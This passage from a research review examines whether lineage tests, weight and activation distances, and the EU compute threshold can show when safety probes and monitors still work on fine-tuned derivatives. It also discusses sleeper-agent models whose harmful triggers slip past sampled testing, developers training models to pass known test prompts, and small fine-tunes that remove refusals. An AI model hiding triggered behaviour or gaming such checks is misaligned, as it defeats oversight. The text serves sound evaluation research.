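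The gap between related and unrelated models is less clear on other sets of models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a re-run of REEF on 34 public models. Ranking the candidates by CKA put the right one first for 15 of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 21, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97. Tang and colleagues' seven unrelated pre-trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have labelled every pair as related. Differences in preprocessing may explain some of this. The re-run followed REEF in dividing each activation dimension by its spread, which stops a few very large dimensions from dominating the score. A CKA cut-off therefore can't be reused in a new set-up without first measuring how unrelated models score there.

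The same problem affects one of REEF's successes. FuseLLM 7B combines Llama 2 with OpenLLaMA and MPT by learning from their output probabilities. Its CKA was 0.9996 with Llama 2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count all three as correct identifications, but 0.62 and 0.67 are typical scores for unrelated models in Tang and colleagues' test.

### Distances between weights

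WizardMath's weights had probably not moved much, although the weight cosine in the table falls from 0.9985 for Vicuna to 0.0250 for WizardMath. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to longer training, but a second weight-based score, computed from the last two layers, was still 0.9994 for WizardMath. If its developers had added a token to the vocabulary, for example, every later weight would have shifted position in the flattened list, and the cosine would have compared the wrong pairs.

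Horwitz and colleagues used weight distance to reconstruct family trees of models. They measured distance as the L2 norm of the difference between two models' weights in each layer, averaged over layers. For LoRA models, they used the rank of the difference instead. In one family of 21 models, the distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of fine-tuning steps between two models on the tree. They told parent from child by the number of extreme values in the weights, which tended to rise during pre-training and fall during fine-tuning. An algorithm then linked the models into the tree with the smallest total distance.

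The method has no fixed cut-off, since it links the closest models and the user must specify the number of families. On four collections of 105 image-recognition models, 83% to 100% of the recovered links had the right parent and direction. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4%, and quantizing half of the models lowered it by less than 1%. On five published versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the method got one link wrong. These tests did not include language models.

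Of all the lineage measures, this one comes closest to tracking how much training a model has had. But Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model identically except for the random seed, and the copies ended up further from one another than from their parent. This helps in finding the parent, but it makes the measure less suited to detecting meaningful change, because two models with the same training and presumably similar behaviour look more different than a model before and after that training.

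*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a lineage score that compares two models' weights and doesn't change when the units within a layer are reordered. Each layer's per-token network has one matrix that reads from the activation and another that writes back to it, and the product of the two doesn't depend on the order of the units between them. In trained networks, this product tends to align with the identity matrix whether or not the models are related, so Thakur and Khoury subtract that part. The lineage score is the cosine between the two models' remainders, averaged over layers.

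One cut-off for deciding whether a model descends from a reference model is the highest score that any independently trained model achieves against the reference. If the unrelated models are independent of one another, a new unrelated model exceeds the highest of *n* such scores with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). The Llama 2 comparison used seven unrelated models, so that probability could be as high as one in eight. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 19 models. The score ranked every descendant above every unrelated model in two small benchmarks, one of them with GPT-2-style models of about 30 million parameters. The descendants had undergone fine-tuning, LoRA training, pruning of up to 70% of the weights, or quantization. Student models trained from fresh weights to imitate another model's outputs scored near zero.

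Other scores use summary statistics. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes a score that takes the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer and correlates these values between two models. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that such coarse statistics fail to distinguish models in many lineage cases.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a 2025 dispute over such a curve. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, and Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. People argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

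Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines four weight-based scores into a probability that one model descends from another. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive but unresolved. They chose these cut-offs because they regard a false accusation as the worst error. In a test of 15 published models, each compared with eight possible bases, the tool found all 13 true parents and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. With that many pairs, the true false-match rate could still be as high as about 3%. The tool cannot detect distillation into fresh weights, because the new model contains none of the teacher's weights.

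### Agreement between outputs

When a model is available only as a commercial service, a tester has to rely on its replies. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the next token that two models choose on the same random prompts. They conclude that one model descends from the other only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspected descendant agrees with each of a set of unrelated control models, at an overall significance level of 0.05. They reject a fixed threshold, such as 20% agreement, because agreement depends on how heavily the model was fine-tuned and for what.

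Suppose a model agrees with its supposed parent on 50% of prompts and with the closest control on 46%. With 3,000 prompts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time, so the test classifies the model as a descendant. With 500 prompts, it would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the test doesn't. The result depends on the controls and the number of prompts as well as the models. With 3,000 prompts and these controls, the result would be the same whether the model agreed with its supposed parent on 50% or 90% of prompts.

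With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real relationships. Beyond 1,000 prompts, adding more uncovered more true relationships but also more false ones, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered more than the number of prompts. With four random controls, only 55% of reported relationships were real in one benchmark and fewer than 10% in the other. Nikolić and colleagues warn that very heavy modification could make a true descendant undetectable. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a re-run on 176 models in which the test missed 14 of 160 derivatives and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

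Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found that the accuracy of Nikolić and colleagues' test depends on prompt format. When they gave pre-trained models raw text and chat models their usual conversation format, the test had an AUC of 0.556, close to chance. When every model received raw text, the AUC rose to 0.988. A difference in output agreement can therefore reflect the prompt format more than the effects of training.

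Their own test uses multiple-choice questions, so that differences in wording don't matter. It selects 40 questions from 3,000 and counts how often the suspect model gives the same answer as the source model when the options appear in different orders. On 770 pairs from 56 models, with the cut-off set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would exceed it, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs. When the researchers changed system prompts and sampling settings or added retrieved documents, it identified 93.5%.

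| Test | What it compares | Cut-off | Errors | Changes it withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | CKA of activations at one layer | None stated | Right candidate not ranked first for 7 of 22 models, in a re-run | Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens, pruning, reordering |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Average distance between weights | None fixed, since it links the closest models | 0–17% of links wrong | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization |
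| Thakur and Khoury | Products of weight matrices | Highest score of any unrelated model | Perfect ranking on two small benchmarks | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, reordering |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Four weight-based scores | 0.90 probability | None in 120 pairs | Fine-tuning, quantization |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Next-token choices | Significantly above every control | 5–10% of reports wrong, 10–20% of derivatives missed | Published fine-tunes, though not changes of prompt format |
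| Zhang, Safronov and Martin | Answers to 40 selected questions | Score that 1% of unrelated pairs exceed | 12% of derivatives missed | Fine-tuning, merging, quantization, changes of prompt |

### Why a good lineage test is a poor detector of change

A lineage test works well if it still matches a derivative to its base after a lot of further training. Checking whether findings about the base model still hold requires a measure that changes when training alters something important, and choosing a measure for its stability under fine-tuning discards information about such changes.

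Stemma selects questions for which the source model gives the same answer by a wide margin, however the options are ordered, so that small changes from fine-tuning won't flip the answer. The answer must also be wrong and one that an unrelated model rarely gives. Qwen2.5 7B and its chat version agreed on 32 of 40 random questions and 39 of 40 selected ones. An auditor studying the effects of chat training would start with the eight disagreements on the random questions, but the selection removes nearly all questions of that kind.

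Researchers place the cut-off between descendants of a base model and unrelated models. In REEF's experiment, that gap runs from about 0.22 to 0.997, so almost any value inside it would separate the two groups. But a finding about the base model may hold for some descendants and fail for others, and all of them may sit at the top of the scale. The six fine-tuned models in the earlier table lie between 0.9947 and 0.9985, and nobody knows whether any point in that range separates the models for which a finding holds from those for which it fails. Likewise, a 0.90 probability of descent does not indicate how likely a refusal probe is to still work.

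Lineage tests can still indicate when a base model's probes are unlikely to work on a supposed derivative. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama 2 7B's activations to separate true answers from false ones, then applied them unchanged to other models. Accuracy was about 80% on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and about 50%, no better than guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral 7B. A score near 50% is therefore a warning, but a high score only means that the base's probes are worth testing on the derivative.

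### One third of the original compute

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

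A modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. In that case, according to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model counts as posing systemic risk and one third of 10²³ otherwise. The consultation draft set the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a tenth of the lower of those two figures, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

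Compute has practical advantages over every distance measure in this field. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the European Commission (2025) guidelines include an annex on estimating it from the hardware used or from the model's architecture. The estimate doesn't require choosing texts, layers or tokens, or having access to the base model's internals. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* described a related compute criterion, used to decide whether a model is general-purpose, as fairly straightforward and easy for companies to assess.

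The rule determines who has legal duties, so it treats identical changes differently depending on who makes them. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. When a modifier exceeds the threshold, its duties cover only the modification. This assumes that the original provider's documentation still describes everything else about the model, an assumption that transfer tests are designed to check.

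### Small training runs with large effects

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning would be a poor guide to whether findings about the base model still hold. In a rough calculation for Llama 2 7B, which was pre-trained on about 2 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold is about 670 billion tokens. This model may be too small to count as general-purpose under the guidelines, but the proportions are the same for larger ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues needed no more than 400 examples to make chat models accept harmful requests. If each example had 500 tokens and the model saw it ten times, the training would use 2 million tokens, which is one millionth of the pre-training and less than 1/300,000 of the threshold.

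Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without harmful intent, as training on 10,000 everyday instructions did to a chat model in the *DataShield* experiment. Capabilities can also change with little training compute. Sehanobish and Lovering more than doubled a small model's accuracy on competition mathematics by training 10,000 adapter values. Pruning can remove half of a model's weights with no training compute.

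The rule can also give the opposite error. Llemma's 700 billion tokens are about 35% of Llama 2's pre-training, so if one outside developer had done all of that training, the rule would class Llemma as a new model. Yet its CKA with Llama 2 is 0.996, which the other threshold would class as a close relative. Neither result shows whether a particular probe or circuit from Llama 2 works on Llemma.

Because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle find that a modification below it had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But the FAQ equates the exceptional circumstances with crossing the threshold, which suggests that such a finding would be unusual.

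### Capability levels in developers' own policies

The European rule never treats the original provider's further training as a new model, so any threshold for that training has to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's own safety policy. Anthropic's policy long relied on capability thresholds. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions defined capability levels, matched them with the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, summarised the commitment as not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. After a 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, instead centres on a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with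 provisions for external review.

A capability level requires testing the changed model itself, rather than inferring its abilities from something else. But it covers only what a model can do. If fine-tuning makes a model comply with a dangerous request that it already knew how to answer but used to refuse, the model has gained no capability. It can therefore stay at the same level while a finding about its refusals becomes false.

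## What it would take to validate a threshold

Neither lineage cut-offs nor the one-third compute rule shows when tools built for a base model stop working on its derivatives, so a cut-off for that purpose needs its own validation study. The study would have to test the cut-off on derivatives that were not used to choose it.

### Deciding what counts as failure

A validation study has to start from one finding or tool and state how much loss counts as failure. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) comes closest to this. Duan trained linear probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Duan then ran the probes unchanged on twelve kinds of quantized or fine-tuned versions of the same models.

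Duan fixed the criteria before the full run. The analysis included a probe only if its AUC on the base model was at least 0.75. It counted an AUC fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 after the update as an operational failure. Big drops occurred in 1.9% of the quantization cases and in 43% to 54% of the cases for each kind of fine-tuning. That contrast held for big-drop cutoffs anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07.

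AUC may still be the wrong measure for a working monitor, which usually has to run with few false positives. For the harmful-request probe, AUC fell by a median of 0.024, well within Duan's limit. But with the cut-off set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. For the high-stakes probe, the median falls were 0.014 in AUC and almost 12 percentage points in detection rate. The criterion should therefore use the detection rate at the false-positive rate at which the monitor will run.

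### Sampling derivatives and testing the cut-off

The sample needs to cover several base families, training methods and amounts of training. Duan's results show why the method matters. On the amount of training, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all six pairs it tested. Undoing a rotation of the activations recovered only about half of the drift.

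Validation also needs more than one training recipe per method. In Duan's study, the XSTest probe was the most stable of the four, with big drops in 7.9% of cases. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also froze XSTest probes and found clear deterioration after small amounts of refusal training.

Someone who has not seen the failure results should compute the distances, because every distance depends on a choice of layer, texts and tokens. A researcher who already knows which derivatives failed can usually find some combination that separates them from the ones that did not.

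Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compare the two sets of measurements by measuring how far each representation is from a reference and how much it differs in function (for example, in probe accuracy), then reporting the rank correlation. They also tested a natural cut-off, which counts a change as detectable once it exceeds the distance between two networks trained from different random starting points. Under either of two distance measures, this cut-off would have missed serious damage to a sentiment probe. When they deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variation, CKA passed the cut-off only after 97% were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance passed it at about 85%, with accuracy down to 70%.

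A rank correlation doesn't show where to set the threshold or how often it will be wrong. To find out, the researcher chooses the threshold using models fine-tuned from some base families, tests it on models from the other families, and reports the rates of false reassurance and false alarms.

These rates have to be reported separately for each training method. Suppose a cut-off passes 20% of the derivatives on which a probe fails and 90% of those on which it works. If 2% of quantized models break the probe, only about 0.5% of the quantized models that pass will be failures. If 45% of fine-tuned models break it, about 15% of the fine-tuned models that pass will be failures. The cut-off has the same error rates in both cases, but a developer could reasonably rely on it only for the quantized models.

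Duan tested predictions on groups left out of the fitting. A model that used only information available before anyone tested the updated version beat a table of group averages in three of four such tests. In one test, which left out a whole family of updates, its predictions had a rank correlation with the actual loss 0.136 higher than the table's. The study covered only two base models, so it is hard to say how well this would work on a third.

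### What zero failures can show

Suppose the tool works on all *n* derivatives below the cut-off. If each is an independent draw that fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Derivatives tested, none failing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
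| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*R-BED* (2026) gives 2,995 trials for a bound of 0.1%. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 93.

In Tsatsos's probe study, AUC fell by no more than 0.05 on either set of prompts for any of the eight pairs of base model and derivative. All eight would have passed a cut-off of 36° on the rotation of the safety direction. Even if the pairs were independent, the true failure rate below that cut-off could be as high as 31%. If the true rate were 7.9%, the rate Duan found for the XSTest probe, eight independent pairs would show no failure about half the time.

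The pairs are not independent. Each base model contributes two of them, three of the four bases belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and all four distilled models come from one DeepSeek recipe. Every probe was trained on the same 450 prompts. Counting base models instead of pairs gives an *n* of 4 and a bound of 53%, and counting families gives an *n* of 2 and a bound of 78%. The pairs are also not a random sample of the derivatives in use, so strictly the bound does not apply to any wider population.

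The result of a validation test also depends on the unit used to count failures. Tsatsos repeated the test with one fixed layer for each family. On the distilled Llama model, the probe's AUC fell by 0.019 on average, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. The nominal 95% interval for the average extended to a fall of 0.068. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) has a similar ambiguity in its test of an evaluation method. Zero errors in 20 components gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate, while zero errors in 54 smaller units gives 5.4%.

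Large studies can also have few independent cases. Duan's 2,520 cases come from two base models and a handful of adapters, each measured at six layers with five versions of every probe. Merging an adapter into the weights or running it separately made almost no difference, so the merged and separate versions are close to duplicates. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) studied 110 ordered pairs built from 11 models and calculated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs, which made the intervals two to three times wider.

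### The four measures as candidates

| | Relative weight change | Activation similarity (CKA, cosine) | Output divergence (KL) | Share of common crosscoder latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Both sets of weights | Activations of both models | Full next-token probabilities of both models | Activations of both models |
| Cost | Very low: one subtraction per weight | Low: one pass of the texts through each model | Low: one pass of the texts through each model | High: more than a day of GPU time for one layer of a small model |
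| Sensitivity to the prompts chosen | None | High | High, and it also depends on reply length | High, through the texts used for training |
| What it misses | Which behaviours the change affects | Low-variance directions and, for CKA, rotation | Internal changes that leave the likely tokens alone | Narrow fine-tunes and rotated directions |
| How easily a developer could satisfy it without preserving the mechanism | Easily, with a small, well-aimed update | Easily, by adding a similarity term to the training objective | Easily on known prompts, by training the model to match the base on them | Easily, by choosing the loss, dictionary size or texts |

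Of the four measures, only weight change can't be distorted by the choice of prompts, but it gives many false alarms. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes partway through pre-training to predict how well a model would perform. One kind, trained at step 200,000, kept an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint despite large changes to the weights. Another kind's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. A threshold on weight change would treat both kinds the same.

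A related weakness of activation similarity is that two models can share a feature that neither uses. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared separately built models and found such features for correctness. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after, so a score from an early layer is weak evidence about the components that produce the decision.

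The last row of the table matters most if a regulator or customer makes the threshold a requirement. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the case where developers have already calibrated a system to pass the test. A developer who knows the test prompts could add a training penalty for diverging from the base on them, which would keep KL low there however far the model moved on other prompts. The tester can make this harder by choosing the prompts and layers after training ends and keeping them private. If the test uses a crosscoder, its training recipe also needs to be fixed.

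### Rare triggers

Some derivatives differ from their base on very few inputs. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave harmfully only after a trigger appears. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, and the KL divergence is 10 on those prompts and zero on all others. The average is 0.0001, which would pass any practical cut-off. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain no trigger about 90% of the time, and both the average and the maximum measured on that sample would then be zero.

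Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, should change one's mind. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the model does harm on 0.1% of prompts as if it does harm on 0.05%, so it barely favours the lower rate. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

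Kaur proposes a better search instead of a longer list of prompts. If a procedure for finding harmful behaviour succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one, a single unsuccessful attempt provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. These rates are illustrative, and a procedure that good may not exist for a well-hidden trigger.

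An ordinary transfer test can also miss the triggered behaviour, because a probe can score perfectly on prompts without the trigger. Measuring weight change does detect the edit that planted the trigger, but it can't separate that edit from a harmless one of the same size. A crosscoder is unlikely to isolate the behaviour unless its training texts include the trigger.

### Forecasting the effects of training

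*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents the SAE-based Transferability Score, which is meant to predict the effects of fine-tuning before it happens. Computing the score requires only the starting model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on it, and sample answers from the planned training data and the subjects of interest.

The method first runs the starting model on questions from the training set, with and without two worked answers placed earlier in the prompt. The 100 latents whose activations change most become the forecast of what fine-tuning will change. For each other subject, the method then compares the same latents with and without five worked examples from that subject:

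score = average over questions of Σ (h_j with examples − h_j without)²

where h_j is the activation of latent *j* and the sum covers the 100 latents. A high score predicts a large change in accuracy on that subject.

To validate the score, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 817 mathematics problems and measured the change in accuracy across subjects in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The score correlated with the size of the change at 0.77 to 0.81 in the three models. A simpler version, which adds up the latents' activations on each subject, had correlations from 0.60 to 0.90. In Qwen, 57 of the 100 latents forecast to change were among the 100 that changed most. Training Qwen on code or health data instead gave correlations of 0.77 and 0.71, respectively.

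In the Qwen model, the similarity between representations before and after fine-tuning, a measure of how far the model moved, had a correlation of 0.61 with the change in accuracy. The score had a correlation of 0.79, even though only the similarity measure used the fine-tuned model.

The validation is narrower than it appears from these figures. The correlations include only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction, though this matters little here because accuracy fell in nearly every subject. The correlation was low under reinforcement learning, and it recovered only when Zhang and colleagues replaced the forecast latents with those that had actually changed. Identifying those latents requires the trained model.

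The score also ranks subjects within one fine-tuned model, while a distance threshold has to distinguish between fine-tuned models. The score forecasts accuracy, so a good forecast doesn't show that a probe or circuit from the base model still works. The method assumes that the autoencoder's latents keep their meanings after fine-tuning. One could check whether the forecast latents include those a particular probe depends on, but that adaptation would need its own validation.

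### Rival proposals

**One general cut-off** would be the easiest rule to apply, because a developer would compute a single number and an outsider with the weights could check it. The case for it is strongest at very small distances, where a strict cut-off could clear derivatives like the reinforcement-learning models in Tsatsos's early run, which had barely changed. But a strict cut-off would also flag many fine-tuned models on which most tools work. A looser one would have to account for differences between tools. In Duan's results, the same set of updates caused big drops in 57% of cases for the personal-information probe and 8% for the XSTest probe. There is also no obvious choice of measure. Klabunde and colleagues describe a benchmark that compared more than 20 measures of representational similarity with differences in models' outputs, and none was consistently the best.

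**A cut-off for each tool and property** fits that evidence better, and Armstrong and colleagues give the strongest reason to think one could work. They transferred tools from one model to another using a linear map fitted on unlabelled prompts run through both. Their coverage score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the variation across those prompts covers the direction the tool uses. For refusal directions, runs that scored at least 0.95 recovered an average of 99% of the effect of the target model's own direction, and 94% of those runs recovered at least 80%. Runs that scored below 0.8 recovered an average of 4%.

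This is a real threshold, but it reflects whether the prompts suit the tool, not how far apart the models are. When the prompts for the map stayed the same, the score did not rank pairs of models (a correlation of −0.05 for refusal). Armstrong and colleagues also report the cut-offs on the same runs they used to find them, and most of their pairs are separately trained models. Validating a cut-off for each tool would take many tests. Bounding the failure rate at 5% for each of three training methods needs at least 177 independent derivatives in total below the cut-off, with no failures, and each new tool needs its own tests on them.

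Using distance as a quick screen before a transfer test requires less of the distance measure. Only derivatives above the cut-off get a transfer test. The measurement may already exist, since *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends checking KL divergence from the base on neutral prompts every 25 to 50 training steps. A screen for a safety monitor would also need safety prompts.

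A screen is more dependable for deciding what to test first than what to skip. Armstrong and colleagues inserted one model's mapped activations into another and measured the resulting KL divergence. Choosing the source model with the lowest divergence raised the average recovery of refusal from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best possible choice. Duan likewise recommends rechecking after any fine-tuning and using predictions to decide the order. Stale probes can be easy to fix, since realigning the updated model's activations without labels repaired all 111 that needed repair in Duan's test.

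If derivatives below the cut-off skip the transfer test, a random sample of them should still get it. If there are 1,000 such derivatives and the monitor fails on 5% of them, 50 would be running a broken monitor. Testing 59 at random would probably find at least one of these, and repeating the audit would help check whether the cut-off still works as training methods change.

Using only transfer tests avoids inferring validity from distance. Tsatsos recommends this for probes, where screening by distance first would save little beyond the labels, because computing CKA and KL also requires running the fine-tuned model. Testing a circuit means repeating interventions on many components, so a screen could save a great deal of effort, but none of the validation work described here covers circuits.

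A transfer test can also be wrong. For one of Tsatsos's distilled models, the nominal interval around the change in AUC was ±0.042, almost as large as the 0.05 margin for failure, and Tsatsos warns that it understates the uncertainty. With 450 prompts, a probe whose AUC had really dropped by 0.05 could pass, so a validation study needs to plan the number and variety of test prompts in advance, as well as the number of derivatives.
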